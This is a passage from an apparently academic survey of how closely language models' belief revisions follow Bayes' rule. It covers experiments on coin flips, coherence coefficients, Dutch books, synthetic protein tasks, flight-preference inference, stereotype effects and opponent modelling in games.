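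Chlon and colleagues tested whether a model tracks and uses a much simpler quantity than a motive, the running count of ones in a sequence. They recovered the count almost perfectly from the internal activations of Qwen2.5-7B with a linear probe, a simple regression trained to recover one quantity. Because a model may carry information that it never uses, they also copied the part of the activations that mattered for the count from one prompt into another. This restored 85 to 88% of the difference between the model's predictions for the two prompts, whereas copying random parts of the same size had almost no effect. The model therefore used the count to make its predictions. A similar experiment on motives would need prompts for which the correct motive is known, and Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that a record of choices alone cannot establish that motive.

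## Tests of belief revision against a computed answer

When a hypothesis concerns a coin or an urn, an experimenter can calculate the correct posterior and compare a model's answer with it. Doing this for Ruth requires first settling how often kind and selfish organisers take the good shift, so researchers have mostly run exact tests on impersonal hypotheses. Some experimenters supply the likelihoods, as Edwards did when he fixed the mix of chips. Others take the likelihoods from the model and check whether its revisions agree with them, which tests whether the model is consistent but not whether it is right.

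### Coin flips

Suppose a coin has an unknown bias and every bias is equally likely at the start. An ideal observer who has seen k heads in n flips assigns a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) to heads on the next flip.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested small open models, reading the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" directly from each model. Before seeing any flips, every model favoured heads. Models that had only been pretrained gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80% whatever bias the prompt described. Models also trained to follow instructions did somewhat better. Showing the models flips worked better than describing the coin. Three flips improved the predictions significantly, though some error remained even after 100.

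Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to poor priors and little to faulty updating, but their own fits make this less clear. They showed models 100 flips of a coin that had a 75% chance of heads for the first 50 and a 75% chance of tails for the last 50. They compared the models' predictions with those of an observer who multiplies the weight of all earlier evidence by a factor γ at each new flip. Ordinary Bayesian updating has γ = 1. The best fit was 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.47 for its instruction-trained version. Under this rule, the total weight of all flips seen so far can never exceed that of 1/(1 − γ) new flips, which is about eight for the first model and fewer than two for the second.

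Discounting suits a coin that changes, but if Ruth's motive is fixed, it is a mistake that is confusing to diagnose. An observer who multiplied the log-odds about her by 0.47 before each update would drop from 95% to 57% after one self-serving choice, when Bayes' rule gives 86%. But the same observer would never go below 11%, however many good shifts she took for herself.

Model size also affects the kind of error. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models, with 3 to 70 billion weights, one coin flip per turn over a 100-turn conversation. The smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger models' estimates often went too far towards 0 or 100%.

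A prediction does not show how firmly a model holds it. An observer who has seen one head in two flips and another who has seen 32 in 64 both predict heads at 50%. After sixteen more flips with twelve heads, the first should move to 70% and the second only to 55%. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, turned this difference into a measure of a belief's weight, the number of new flips it is worth:

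weight = m × a ÷ S

Here m is the number of new flips, a is how strongly the final prediction follows the old proportion of heads, and S is how strongly it follows the new proportion. For an ideal observer, the weight equals the number of old flips.

Nine models with 8 to 397 billion weights were each given the results of 64 flips. When the flips were listed one by one, the models revised their beliefs as much as a Bayesian observer would after 20 to 53 flips. When the prompt gave only the totals, the range was 9 to 151. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the models first wrote out the counts in a reasoning step, the range narrowed to between 58 and 67 in both formats, but their answers then followed the written counts even when those were wrong.

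If kindness is a matter of degree, as it is in Stanley and colleagues' model, the amount of evidence behind a judgement of someone's motives affects how far new evidence should change it. Two observers may expect the same conduct from Ruth next week, but one who has seen several years of rotas should be much harder to sway than one who has seen a single rota. The coin results suggest that a language model's resistance to changing its view could depend on whether the user listed Ruth's past shifts or summarised them.

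### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

For most statements in ordinary language, no experimenter can work out the likelihoods. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, took them from the model itself. Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation, over many examples, between two quantities:

expected change = log (P(evidence | A) ÷ P(evidence | B))

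observed change = log-odds of A over B after the evidence − log-odds before it

In one example, A and B are two candidates for a speaker's favourite author, Shakespeare and Jane Austen, and the evidence is the speaker's remark about preferring to read social observers. Separate runs of the model give the probability of each name without the remark and after it, and the probability of the remark after each name. The full test has 6,460 such comparisons in ten categories.

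A correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line, regardless of the line's slope or height. The following table shows changes in log-odds, where a positive number means a shift towards the view that Ruth acts for others.

| Evidence | Expected change | Model that moves half as far | The same model, plus 1.2 every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth takes the good shift | −1.10 | −0.55 | +0.65 |
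| She takes a shift twice as desirable | −2.20 | −1.10 | +0.10 |
| She gives up the good shift | +1.10 | +0.55 | +1.75 |
| Correlation with the expected change | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The models in the third and last columns both get a perfect score, but the one in the third column is conservative and the one in the last is entrenched, meaning it grows surer of Ruth's kindness whatever she does. To find these faults, a researcher also needs the gradient of the line, which is 0.5 for both models and should be 1, and the point where the line crosses the axis.

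The coefficient rose with model size, from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion weights, and its correlation with the logarithm of size was 0.91. It also rose with scores on four of six standard capability benchmarks, including tests of graduate-level science and difficult mathematics. But every model's gradient was well below 1. Among the ten models whose figures Imran and colleagues list, the gradients ranged from 0.30 to 0.48, and between 24% and 36% of each model's revisions went in the wrong direction.

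These gradients probably exaggerate the conservatism. Each gradient is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads, so scatter alone lowers it. Dividing by the correlation shows that the spread of the observed changes was 50 to 74% of the spread of the expected ones. Imran and colleagues also found lower gradients where the evidence sentence was less probable, and a sentence can be improbable because of its wording as well as its content. All the models were pretrained but had no further training.

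The finding on model size is compatible with the coin experiments, because a larger model's revisions can follow its own likelihoods more closely and still be too large or too small. Other researchers have applied the coefficient to beliefs about opponents in repeated games.

### With reasoning and with code

Most of these models had to answer immediately. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compared this with letting a model reason at length before answering, and with letting it write and run programs.

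The first tests checked whether a model's probabilities were consistent with each other. In separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro put the chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 at 35%, and the chance that it would not at 88%. Someone who bought a bet on each outcome at those prices, each paying $1 if correct, would spend $1.23 and collect $1. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book. Other tests compared the probabilities a model gave for two wordings of the same event, or for nested events, where the narrower event cannot be more probable than the wider one.

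When the questions came in separate conversations, more than half of the scenarios produced a Dutch book for nearly every combination of model and rule. Within a single conversation, Gemini's failure rate fell to 10%, and Gemma-4-31B failed in only one of 30 scenarios. Filbry and colleagues counted even the smallest discrepancy as a failure, so some of the failures across conversations must come from random variation between answers. Within one conversation, a model can adjust each answer to fit the last. A user who asks in one conversation whether Ruth is kind and in another whether she is selfish may still get inconsistent numbers.

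The second test was a game of 20 Questions about animals. The model judged how well each candidate animal fitted all the answers together, and separately estimated how probable each answer would be for that animal. Filbry and colleagues multiplied these estimates and compared the product with the overall judgment. This is in effect the test for misaggregation that Edwards's work suggests, using the model's own likelihoods instead of the chips.

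For the third, called ProteinWorld, they invented proteins and laboratory experiments so that the model could not rely on anything it had read. The prompt states the prior, the distribution of hidden attributes for each protein, and how those attributes produce experimental results. A program can therefore calculate the correct posterior. The researchers measured a model's distance from it by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

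divergence = sum over hypotheses of reference probability × log (reference probability ÷ model's probability)

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and it becomes large if the model assigns almost no probability to something that is still plausible given the evidence.

One example starts with four equally probable proteins and a single measurement. The result is about 29 times more probable for Xylocorein than for Nebulase and practically rules out the other two proteins, so the correct probabilities are 96.7% for Xylocorein and 3.3% for Nebulase. Without reasoning, Gemma-4-31B gave 64.3% and 35.7%, a divergence of 0.32. It ranked the proteins correctly, but its odds were 1.8 to 1 instead of 29 to 1. On the log-odds scale, it made 17% of the required revision, slightly less than the slowest rate in Edwards's rule of thumb for people. With reasoning, the same model calculated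 the likelihood for each protein and arrived at 96.7%.

The full experiment had 40 runs in each environment. Without reasoning, all five models diverged substantially from the reference after a few observations, and the probability they gave to the true answer ended at least 30 percentage points below an ideal experimenter's. Three of the models could also reason at length. On the simpler version of ProteinWorld, this brought their divergence close to zero however many experiments they had seen, and the remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes. In 20 Questions, Gemma-4-31B's judgments stayed mostly consistent with its own likelihoods for up to ten questions.

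A harder version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula, so the solver has to approximate the likelihoods by simulation. The table below gives Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers in one example after two experiments.

| Protein | Reference | Reasoning | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36.0% | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% |
| Glycorectin | 21.6% | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% |
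| Luminase | 16.2% | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% |
| Somatoplexin | 26.1% | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% |

With reasoning alone, the model set up the problem correctly and identified the need for a simulation, but it could not run one, so it made up the output. When the instructions ruled out simulation, it replaced distributions with their averages and assigned zero probability to two proteins whose combined probability should have been 42%, an error that no later evidence could correct. With code, it wrote a correct program, and its probability for every protein was within two percentage points of the correct value.

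### Stubborn and forgetful observers

Reasoning helps less when a model has to decide what evidence to collect. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) gave people and models four buttons, one of which lights up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. After 2 to 15 presses, the player names the biased button. A red light multiplies the odds that a button is the biased one by 1.8, and a green light divides them by 5, so one green light outweighs two red ones.

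People named the right button in about 61% of games, compared with 67.8% for an ideal player. To separate the effect of poor presses from that of wrong conclusions, Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often each player would have succeeded by drawing the best conclusion from the presses they made. People lost 1.5 percentage points through their choice of presses and 5.8 through their conclusions. Models with extended reasoning lost 5.1 points through their presses and 2.9 through their conclusions. Across the eight models tested with and without it, extended reasoning reduced the loss from wrong conclusions by 10.9 points and the loss from poor presses by 3.0. A model could therefore weigh Ruth's choices well and still be bad at deciding what else to ask about her.

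The researchers also fitted a model of how each player departed from the ideal, with one parameter for memory. A forgetful player gives old evidence less weight than new, and a stubborn one gives full weight to the first piece of evidence and less to each later one. A stubborn observer who gave each of Ruth's choices 82% as much weight as the one before would be at 55% after three self-serving choices, instead of the 41% given by Bayes' rule. The best players, human or not, weighted old and new evidence almost equally, while many weak models were strongly stubborn or forgetful. In one game played by the open model gpt-oss-20b, the evidence pointed first to one button and later to another. The model switched buttons when run with high reasoning effort but stayed with the first when run with low effort.

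This kind of stubbornness is an attachment to early evidence. It isn't evidence about the prior a model learned from text, since all four buttons were equally probable at the start. It would affect how a model judges Ruth's motives in a story that opens with her good deeds.

A second parameter, the sharpness of the final choice, works like β in the softmax rule. It accounted for 63% of the differences between models in the loss from wrong conclusions. At a sharpness of 1, a player with even memory and no favourite button names each button at a rate equal to its probability. Sharpness multiplies the accumulated evidence, so halving it has the same effect on the final choices as halving the weight of every observation. The fit therefore cannot distinguish conservatism from erratic choosing, though a model's stated probabilities could help to do so.

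### Supplying the likelihoods

In the coin, protein and button tasks, the prompt contains everything needed to calculate the likelihoods. Recent reasoning models can do that calculation when it has an exact solution, and can often approximate it with code when it doesn't. A user who asks about Ruth doesn't supply likelihoods, so the model has to judge how probable her choice is under each motive. If it judges badly, its conclusion can be wrong even when its arithmetic is right.

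Suppose two models each assign a 95% probability to an organiser being kind, and both estimate that a self-interested organiser would take the good shift 75% of the time. The first model's estimate for a kind organiser is 50%, and the second's is 5%. If the organiser takes the good shift three times in a row and both models apply Bayes' rule correctly, the probability that the organiser is kind falls to 85% for the first model and to less than 1% for the second.

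Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, tested how models revise beliefs about people's occupations, not their motives, using likelihoods the models supplied. In the scenario, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimated who was the doctor, revised the estimate after learning that one of the two had performed surgery, and estimated what share of doctors and of nurses perform surgery. The revised estimates were close to those calculated with Bayes' rule from the models' own numbers. But in 99 to 100% of trials, the models estimated that exactly zero percent of nurses perform surgery, which makes the likelihood ratio infinite and the prior irrelevant.

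A likelihood of zero is nearly right for nurses performing surgery, but a person with a given motive could make almost any choice. A model that gave a kind person zero chance of taking the good shift would conclude from one rota that Ruth was unkind. Claude's revised answers also depended on the order of the questions. All 210 were exactly 100% when it gave its likelihoods first, but the median was 95% when it gave them last, which is inconsistent with the zero it then stated. Vitali and Banaji thus found two different likelihoods in the same model, one that it stated and one implied by its revision.

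A language model's direct revision of a belief may be more accurate than the answer Bayes' rule gives from the model's own probabilities. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for models to take in evidence. Some gave nearly Bayesian revisions, but revisions that broke Bayes' rule often led to better results on the task than an exact calculation from the model's own probabilities. They conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong in places. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) similarly found that, on questions about future events, a system that let the model revise its forecast directly was more accurate than one that applied Bayes' rule to likelihoods the model had estimated.

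These results weaken the case for treating self-consistency as the goal. If a model overstates how much a selfish act reveals, revising its view less than its stated likelihoods require brings it closer to the truth. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied fine-tuning on an ideal observer's answers, using flight recommendations. This method avoids the problem only because the designers of that task know the likelihoods.

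The text-trained prior can also affect the likelihoods. A model that assigns a high prior probability to Ruth being kind may suppose that she took the good shift to spare a colleague a long drive, and so estimate that a kind organiser in her place would take it 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio then falls from 3 to 1.25, and after three self-serving choices the probability that she is kind is still 91%. That revision is exactly correct given the model's own likelihoods. An experimenter could look for the distortion by asking the model, in a separate conversation, how often a kind organiser with no history would take the same shift. If the estimate is 25% for the stranger and 60% for Ruth, and nothing in her circumstances explains the difference, the model has counted her reputation twice, once in the prior and again in the likelihoods.

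## Inferring a user's preferences from the choices they make

A preference is simpler than a motive. For example, someone who always books the cheapest flight may be saving for her children or for herself. An observer infers preferences and motives from choices in the same way, but preferences are easier to test because researchers can create artificial users, decide what they want and how they choose, and so know the right answer. Armstrong and Mindermann's difficulty doesn't arise, because the researchers have fixed the choice rule.

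### The flight recommendation task

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had language models act as flight-booking assistants. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights, recommends one, and then learns which one the user prefers. Each flight is described by its departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the model is not told the user's preferences for these features.

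Each feature runs on a scale from 0 to 1, and each user has a weight for each feature, which can be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A weight of −1 on price means a strong preference for cheap flights, 1 means a strong preference for expensive ones, and 0 means indifference. The user always takes the flight with the highest value, where

value = sum over the four features of weight × feature

Five weights on four features make 625 combinations. Qiu and colleagues dropped the user who is indifferent to everything, which leaves 624.

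The Bayesian Assistant, a program used as a comparison for the models, starts by treating all 624 user profiles as equally probable. Because the users never make mistakes, each choice eliminates every profile that would have led to a different choice. The program then recommends the flight that is best under the average of the remaining profiles.

One example user strongly prefers early departures (−1), weakly prefers short flights (−0.5), and doesn't care about stops or price. The table shows one set of flights, with the scale values in brackets.

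| Flight | Departure | Duration | Stops | Price | Value to this user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5:12 pm (0.7) | 30 min (0) | 1 (0.5) | $190 (0.1) | −0.70 |
| 2 | 3:36 pm (0.6) | 12 hr 12 min (0.6) | 2 (1) | $460 (0.4) | −0.90 |
| 3 | 10:00 pm (1) | 10 hr 15 min (0.5) | 2 (1) | $640 (0.6) | −1.25 |

The user takes Flight 1. Someone who cared only about leaving early would have taken Flight 2, and someone who cared only about leaving late would have taken Flight 3, so the choice rules out both. The user could still care only about a low price or only about a short flight. Checking all 624 profiles this way, and keeping those that tie, leaves 265. Of these, 67% prefer shorter flights and 58% prefer cheaper ones, both up from 40%. The share that prefers early departures hardly changes, at 44%. After one round, an ideal observer wrongly suspects that the user wants low prices and has learned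 almost nothing about what the user wants most.

The next choice corrects most of this. The same user chooses a flight at 7:36 am (16 hr 6 min, one stop, $100) over one at 6:48 pm (4 hr 24 min, one stop, $370) and one at 10 pm (20 hours, no stops, $550). Only 93 profiles fit both choices. Of these, 86% include a preference for early departures and none includes a preference for late ones.

### How the models did

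After each round, Qiu and colleagues tested the assistants on 100 new sets of three flights, where guessing would be right 33% of the time. They also recruited 720 people to play the assistant for 48 of the simulated users. None of the models in this table had special training for the task.

| Assistant | Correct after 1 round | Correct after 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |
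| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |

The larger open models learned something, and Llama 3 70B gained more than people did. Gemma 2 9B's recommendations showed no sign of learning. Qiu and colleagues tried several remedies on it. It scored 39% when they asked it to reason step by step, 36% when they replaced clock times and prices with the numbers on the 0-to-1 scale, and 37% when they extended the conversation to 30 rounds. The last result counts against conservatism, because an observer who gave each choice even a little weight would have got much closer to the truth after 30 choices.

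However, to recommend a flight, a model must work out what the user wants and then pick the flight that suits. Gemma also had trouble with the second step. When the researchers gave it the Bayesian Assistant's estimate of the user's preferences, it still recommended the right flight only 38% of the time. Its 37% therefore doesn't show how well it had inferred those preferences itself.

Qiu and colleagues measured the inference alone by asking the models to rate the user's preference for each feature from 1 to 5, then calculating the best flight from those ratings. Gemma's ratings led to the right flight 48% of the time, GPT-4.1 Mini's 50% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's 57%. The ratings contained information that the models had failed to use, but were still much less accurate than the Bayesian Assistant. Gemma's were no better after 30 rounds, when they led to the right flight 43% of the time.

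Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for the belief inside the same model by training linear probes to read the Bayesian Assistant's probabilities from its activations. The probes worked on versions of Gemma fine-tuned for the task but not on the original. They covered only a few positions in the conversation, so they could have missed a belief that the original Gemma forms only when asked about it. That would explain why its ratings were better than chance.

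A similar gap between inferring preferences and using them appears with film ratings. In one part of BayesBench, Samanta and colleagues showed models a new user's ratings, with titles and genres hidden, and asked which of several types the user belonged to. Larger models assigned the true type a higher probability as they saw more ratings, but they did not reliably use that inference to predict the user's next ratings.

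### Typical and unusual users

The prior a model learns from text might explain some of these results. Qiu and colleagues asked two of the models what a user would want before the user had made any choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro expected a preference for cheap, short and early flights, as most travellers would have. Gemma 2 9B mostly expected indifference, apart from a moderate preference for fewer stops. In a later summary of the work, *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) write that models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option, which describes Gemini's stated prior better than Gemma's.

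Gemma was less accurate for users whose profiles were far from the average of its prior. Qiu and colleagues measured this distance on a scale where most users fell between 0 and 2, and Gemma's accuracy in the final round dropped by about 10 percentage points per unit. The Bayesian Assistant, which started from a uniform prior, showed no such drop. In one example with an unusual user, Gemma kept assigning high probability to profiles that the user's choices had already ruled out.

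This is the clearest sign in the flight task that prior expectations persist despite the evidence. But it does not show how much weight Gemma gave the evidence, because a model that ignored the choices and recommended flights based on its expectations of a typical traveller would also do worse on unusual travellers.

The results with real people fit that simpler explanation. Qiu and colleagues asked 500 people to state their preferences and then choose between flights. The untrained models predicted these choices well from the start, since most people want cheaper flights, but they did not improve as they saw more choices. When the researchers scored Gemma's predictions against the choices implied by each person's stated preferences, its accuracy fell from round to round as it saw more evidence.

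A prior that is right on average can still cause problems if it is too narrow. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) asked a language model to estimate a new customer's preferences, such as how many francs a traveller would pay to save an hour. They turned the answers into a prior, which a separate program updated by Bayes' rule as the customer made choices. On seven sets of survey and travel data, this prior made the first prediction 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than a prior that assumed nothing. Most of the benefit came from the model's information about the kind of choice, and details about the individual customer added little on most datasets.

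The model was too confident in its estimates. Arcanjo and colleagues also asked it for a plausible range around each one, and had to widen these ranges about 16-fold before the program could learn from choices. For a bell-shaped prior, the evidence needed to move an estimate grows with the square of the prior's narrowness, so a customer would have to make roughly 256 times as many choices to shift the narrow prior as far as the wide one. A model that used its own ranges as priors would therefore revise its estimates very slowly, even if it followed Bayes' rule exactly.

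Models may not behave as if they believe those ranges. When Arcanjo and colleagues showed the language model the past choices and had it predict the next one directly, it was never significantly better than the separate program and was up to 18 percentage points worse. An overconfident prior could explain this shortfall, but so could the difficulty Gemma had using evidence in the flight task.

The models in the flight experiments are several generations old, and none of them reasons at length by default. *Value of Information* (2026) reuses the task but lets a model ask the user a multiple-choice question first, so it also tests what the model chooses to ask. The best evidence on how newer models infer preferences from choices alone comes from investment decisions.

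### An unfamiliar preference

In *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on customers who divide $100 between two assets with different prices. A coin toss decides which asset pays out. Spending all $100 on the cheaper asset gives the highest average return, while buying equal quantities of both guarantees the same payout whichever way the coin lands.

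The simulated customers differ in two respects. Risk aversion is how quickly additional money loses its value to the customer. Disappointment aversion, written d here, is the extra weight the customer gives to the worse outcome:

value = [1 ÷ (2 + d)] × u(larger payout) + [(1 + d) ÷ (2 + d)] × u(smaller payout)

The function u converts money into value and depends on risk aversion. When d is 0, the two outcomes count equally. When d is 0.9, the worse outcome gets 66% of the weight.

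Both traits make a customer spread the money more evenly, but a customer who is only risk-averse still buys more of the cheaper asset whenever the prices differ. One who also has a d of 0.1 buys exactly equal amounts whenever the prices are within 10% of each other, which happens in about one in ten of the budgets that the researchers generated. Because the customers never make mistakes, a single equal purchase at unequal prices would prove disappointment aversion to any observer who had considered it possible. A customer with a d of 0.1 would make about 13 such purchases in 125 choices.

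The models saw up to 125 past choices and then recommended purchases for 25 new budgets. Kim and colleagues worked out which values of the two traits would best explain the recommendations. For a customer close to the average person (risk aversion of 0.45 and d of 0.1), GPT-5's recommendations were within 5% of the ideal purchases after five choices, but no closer after 125. The risk aversion implied by its recommendations moved towards the true value, but the implied d stayed at zero.

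Economists treat risk aversion as a standard part of decision-making, and far more has been written about it than about disappointment aversion. GPT-5 might have failed to infer disappointment aversion because the prior it learned from text gave that trait little weight. Some of the results fit this explanation. With no past choices to go on, GPT-5 recommended the option with the highest average payoff, which corresponds to zero for both traits. Its estimate of disappointment aversion (d) improved at all levels of risk aversion only for customers with a d of 0.9, whose choices give the strongest evidence of the trait.

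But a low prior alone does not explain the failure. Risk aversion also started at zero, and GPT-5 learned it. With error-free choices, even a very small prior probability of disappointment aversion should have grown to near certainty. Claude Opus 4.1 recovered both traits for most customers, and Gemini 2.5 learned best from those with strong disappointment aversion, although both companies' models were presumably trained on similar economics texts. Three standard statistical methods also recovered both traits, so the choices alone contained the necessary information.

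GPT-5 seems to have copied simple patterns from customers' past choices rather than erred as a cautious observer with a firm prior would. After seeing one customer spend almost everything on asset A when it was cheap, it recommended spending almost everything on asset A even when it was the expensive one. For some customers with mild disappointment aversion, it recommended equal amounts at nearly all prices after seeing 125 choices. Telling GPT-5 beforehand that many customers hate disappointing outcomes would test the prior directly. If it then learned the trait, the problem was probably that it had initially considered the trait unlikely.

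### Stereotypes and what the user says

Language models learn some of their expectations about users from stereotypes in text. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested whether these stereotypes affect what models infer about a user's age, gender, race and social class. These traits are not motives, but the experiment puts a learned association in conflict with direct evidence about a person, which studies of motives rarely do.

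The researchers wrote 14,000 conversations in which a simulated user asks for advice six times and mentions foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits, which in some conversations were stereotypical of a group. They ran the conversations on three small open models. To measure what each model had inferred about the user, they trained linear probes on its activations, compared the probabilities it gave to different groups, and asked it questions. Some questions were direct, such as "What is my race?", while others asked for a story or a recommendation that would depend on the answer.

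When users didn't say who they were, stereotyped interests strongly affected the beliefs the probe decoded. After conversations with stereotypically Asian content, the probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of cases for Gemma 2 9B, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. When the user asked directly, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. The stereotypes did appear in indirect answers. When asked for a story about the user attending a festival from their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

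In other conversations, users first said they belonged to one group, then mentioned interests associated with another. The statement reduced the effect of the stereotypes but did not always remove it. When users introduced themselves as non-binary or white, or mentioned stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, Gemma's probe predicted the stereotyped group more often (56 to 74% of the time) than the stated one (24 to 39%). Llama was less affected, but its probe still predicted the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations. Gemma's indirect answers also mentioned the stereotyped gender more often, by 8 to 26 percentage points.

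A Bayesian observer would rarely be swayed like this. Suppose each of the six interests is twice as common in another group as in the one the user claims to belong to, and one user in a thousand misstates their group. If the interests are independent, together they multiply the odds in favor of the other group by 64, while the user's statement multiplies the odds in favor of the stated group by about 1,000. An observer who started with even odds should still be 94% sure that the statement is true, and surer if the interests tend to go together, as hobbies do.

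Gemma therefore seems to have given weak evidence too much weight, or to have let recent remarks override an earlier and much stronger one. Either error would still involve updating. The probes may exaggerate the effect, because a long conversation about dressmaking could activate a model's representation of women without the model concluding that the user is one. But the change in Gemma's indirect answers suggests that at least part of the effect is real.

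Contrary evidence overrides stereotypes more easily when it comes last and bears directly on the question. In Vitali and Banaji's test with the doctor and the nurse, the information about surgery largely overrode the models' gender-based expectations, though GPT-4o's revised estimates tended to fall a little short of what Bayes' rule gives when applied to its own probabilities.

### Expecting people to be rational

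In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) found that language models expect people to choose more rationally than they do. An observer who made this error about Ruth would over-react to every rota. The researchers asked models to predict people's choices in 9,831 problems, each offering two gambles, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. They defined a perfectly rational gambler as one who always takes the option that pays more on average.

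When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with this rational rule, compared with only 0.48 for people's actual choices. The correlation was 0.93 for GPT-4 Turbo and lower for weaker models, such as 0.57 for Llama 3 8B. Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were noisier, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed not to use the probabilities at all. GPT-4o's predictions came closer to human behaviour when the researchers asked it to predict the choices of monkeys.

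Liu and colleagues then reversed the problem and had the models infer preferences from choices. They described 47 choices between groups of sweets and asked which ones gave more evidence that the person liked a particular sweet. Choosing it over two others, for example, is stronger evidence than choosing it over one. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o ranked the choices almost exactly as people had in an earlier experiment, with a correlation of 0.97, and its ranking matched that of a Bayesian model that assumes fairly rational choosers nearly as closely. When the items were electric shocks, which people choose to avoid, its correlation with people's rankings fell to 0.87.

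People make the same assumption about one another, and a model could have learned it from their writing. But a ranking shows only which choices a model treats as more revealing. It can't show that the model revises its view too much after any of them, so the over-reaction remains a prediction.

How much a choice should change an observer's view of what someone wants depends on how often people choose what they want. Qiu and colleagues found that real people chose the flight that best matched their stated preferences only 60% of the time. Suppose a traveller wants either cheap flights or short ones, with odds of 19 to 1 on cheap, and picks a short, expensive flight from a set of three. If travellers choose what they want 60% of the time and otherwise pick one of the other two at random, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.2, or 3, and the probability that this traveller wants cheap flights falls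 from 95% to 86%. An observer who believes that travellers choose what they want 95% of the time would use a ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.025, or 38, and lower the probability to 33%.

This is the opposite of what a stubborn prior would cause, but a model could have both faults at once. For example, a model might start at odds of 240 to 1 on cheap flights, which is far too confident, and also use the ratio of 38. After one contrary choice, it would reach 86%, which is the right answer. After a second, it would drop to 14%, although the traveller's choices justify a drop only to 68%.

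## Inferring another player's strategy from repeated moves

The simulated travellers and investors did not react to the model. In a repeated game, the other player's moves affect the model's score, so the model has a reason to work out how that player behaves. Games are also convenient for testing belief revision because the experimenter programs the opponent, as with the simulated users, and evidence arrives one move at a time. Researchers can therefore compare each revision with the one that Bayes' rule requires. They can also measure a model's beliefs about its opponent separately from its moves to find out whether a bad move came from a bad belief.

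### Stated and decoded beliefs

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested three open models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) on three games. In the first, two players repeatedly choose A or B at the same time, and a table shows how many points each combination gives them. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability, which the model must infer. The second is a simplified poker in which three copies of the model each hold one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds. The third is The Chameleon, a party game in which three of the four players know which of 16 words is the secret one, and the fourth, the chameleon, does not. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who the chameleon is.

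The researchers obtained stated beliefs by asking the model, and decoded beliefs by training linear probes on its activations just before it chose a move. They compared the two on five hidden facts: the opponent's probabilities, the equilibrium of a game (the pair of strategies where neither player could gain by switching alone), another player's card, the chameleon's identity and the secret word. The decoded beliefs were more accurate on all except the secret word, for which an ordinary probe was impractical. Neither kind was fully accurate, a shortfall that Sobotka and colleagues call the observation-belief gap.

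The comparison favours the probes, because each one learned from hundreds or thousands of labelled games, while the model had only the prompt. To check whether the probes were doing the inference themselves, the researchers trained the same kind of predictor directly on the moves and payoffs. It did nearly as well as the probes at predicting the opponent's probabilities, which are close to a simple count of moves, but no better than chance at predicting the equilibrium or which of two types the opponent was. The model had therefore done some of the inference, whether or not it used the result.

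### More steps, less accuracy

In one version of the first game, the prompt describes two types of opponent and the model has to infer which one it faces. In a sample prompt, type 1 plays A with probability 0.28 and type 2 plays A with probability 0.63. An A therefore favours type 2 by a likelihood ratio of 0.63 ÷ 0.28, or 2.25, and a B favours type 1 by 0.72 ÷ 0.37, or 1.95. An observer who starts at even odds should put type 2 at 69% after an A, and at 54% if a B follows. Each A adds 0.81 to the log-odds of type 2 and each B subtracts 0.67. These amounts are the same in every round, from the first to the fifteenth, because the type is fixed and the moves are independent once the type is known.

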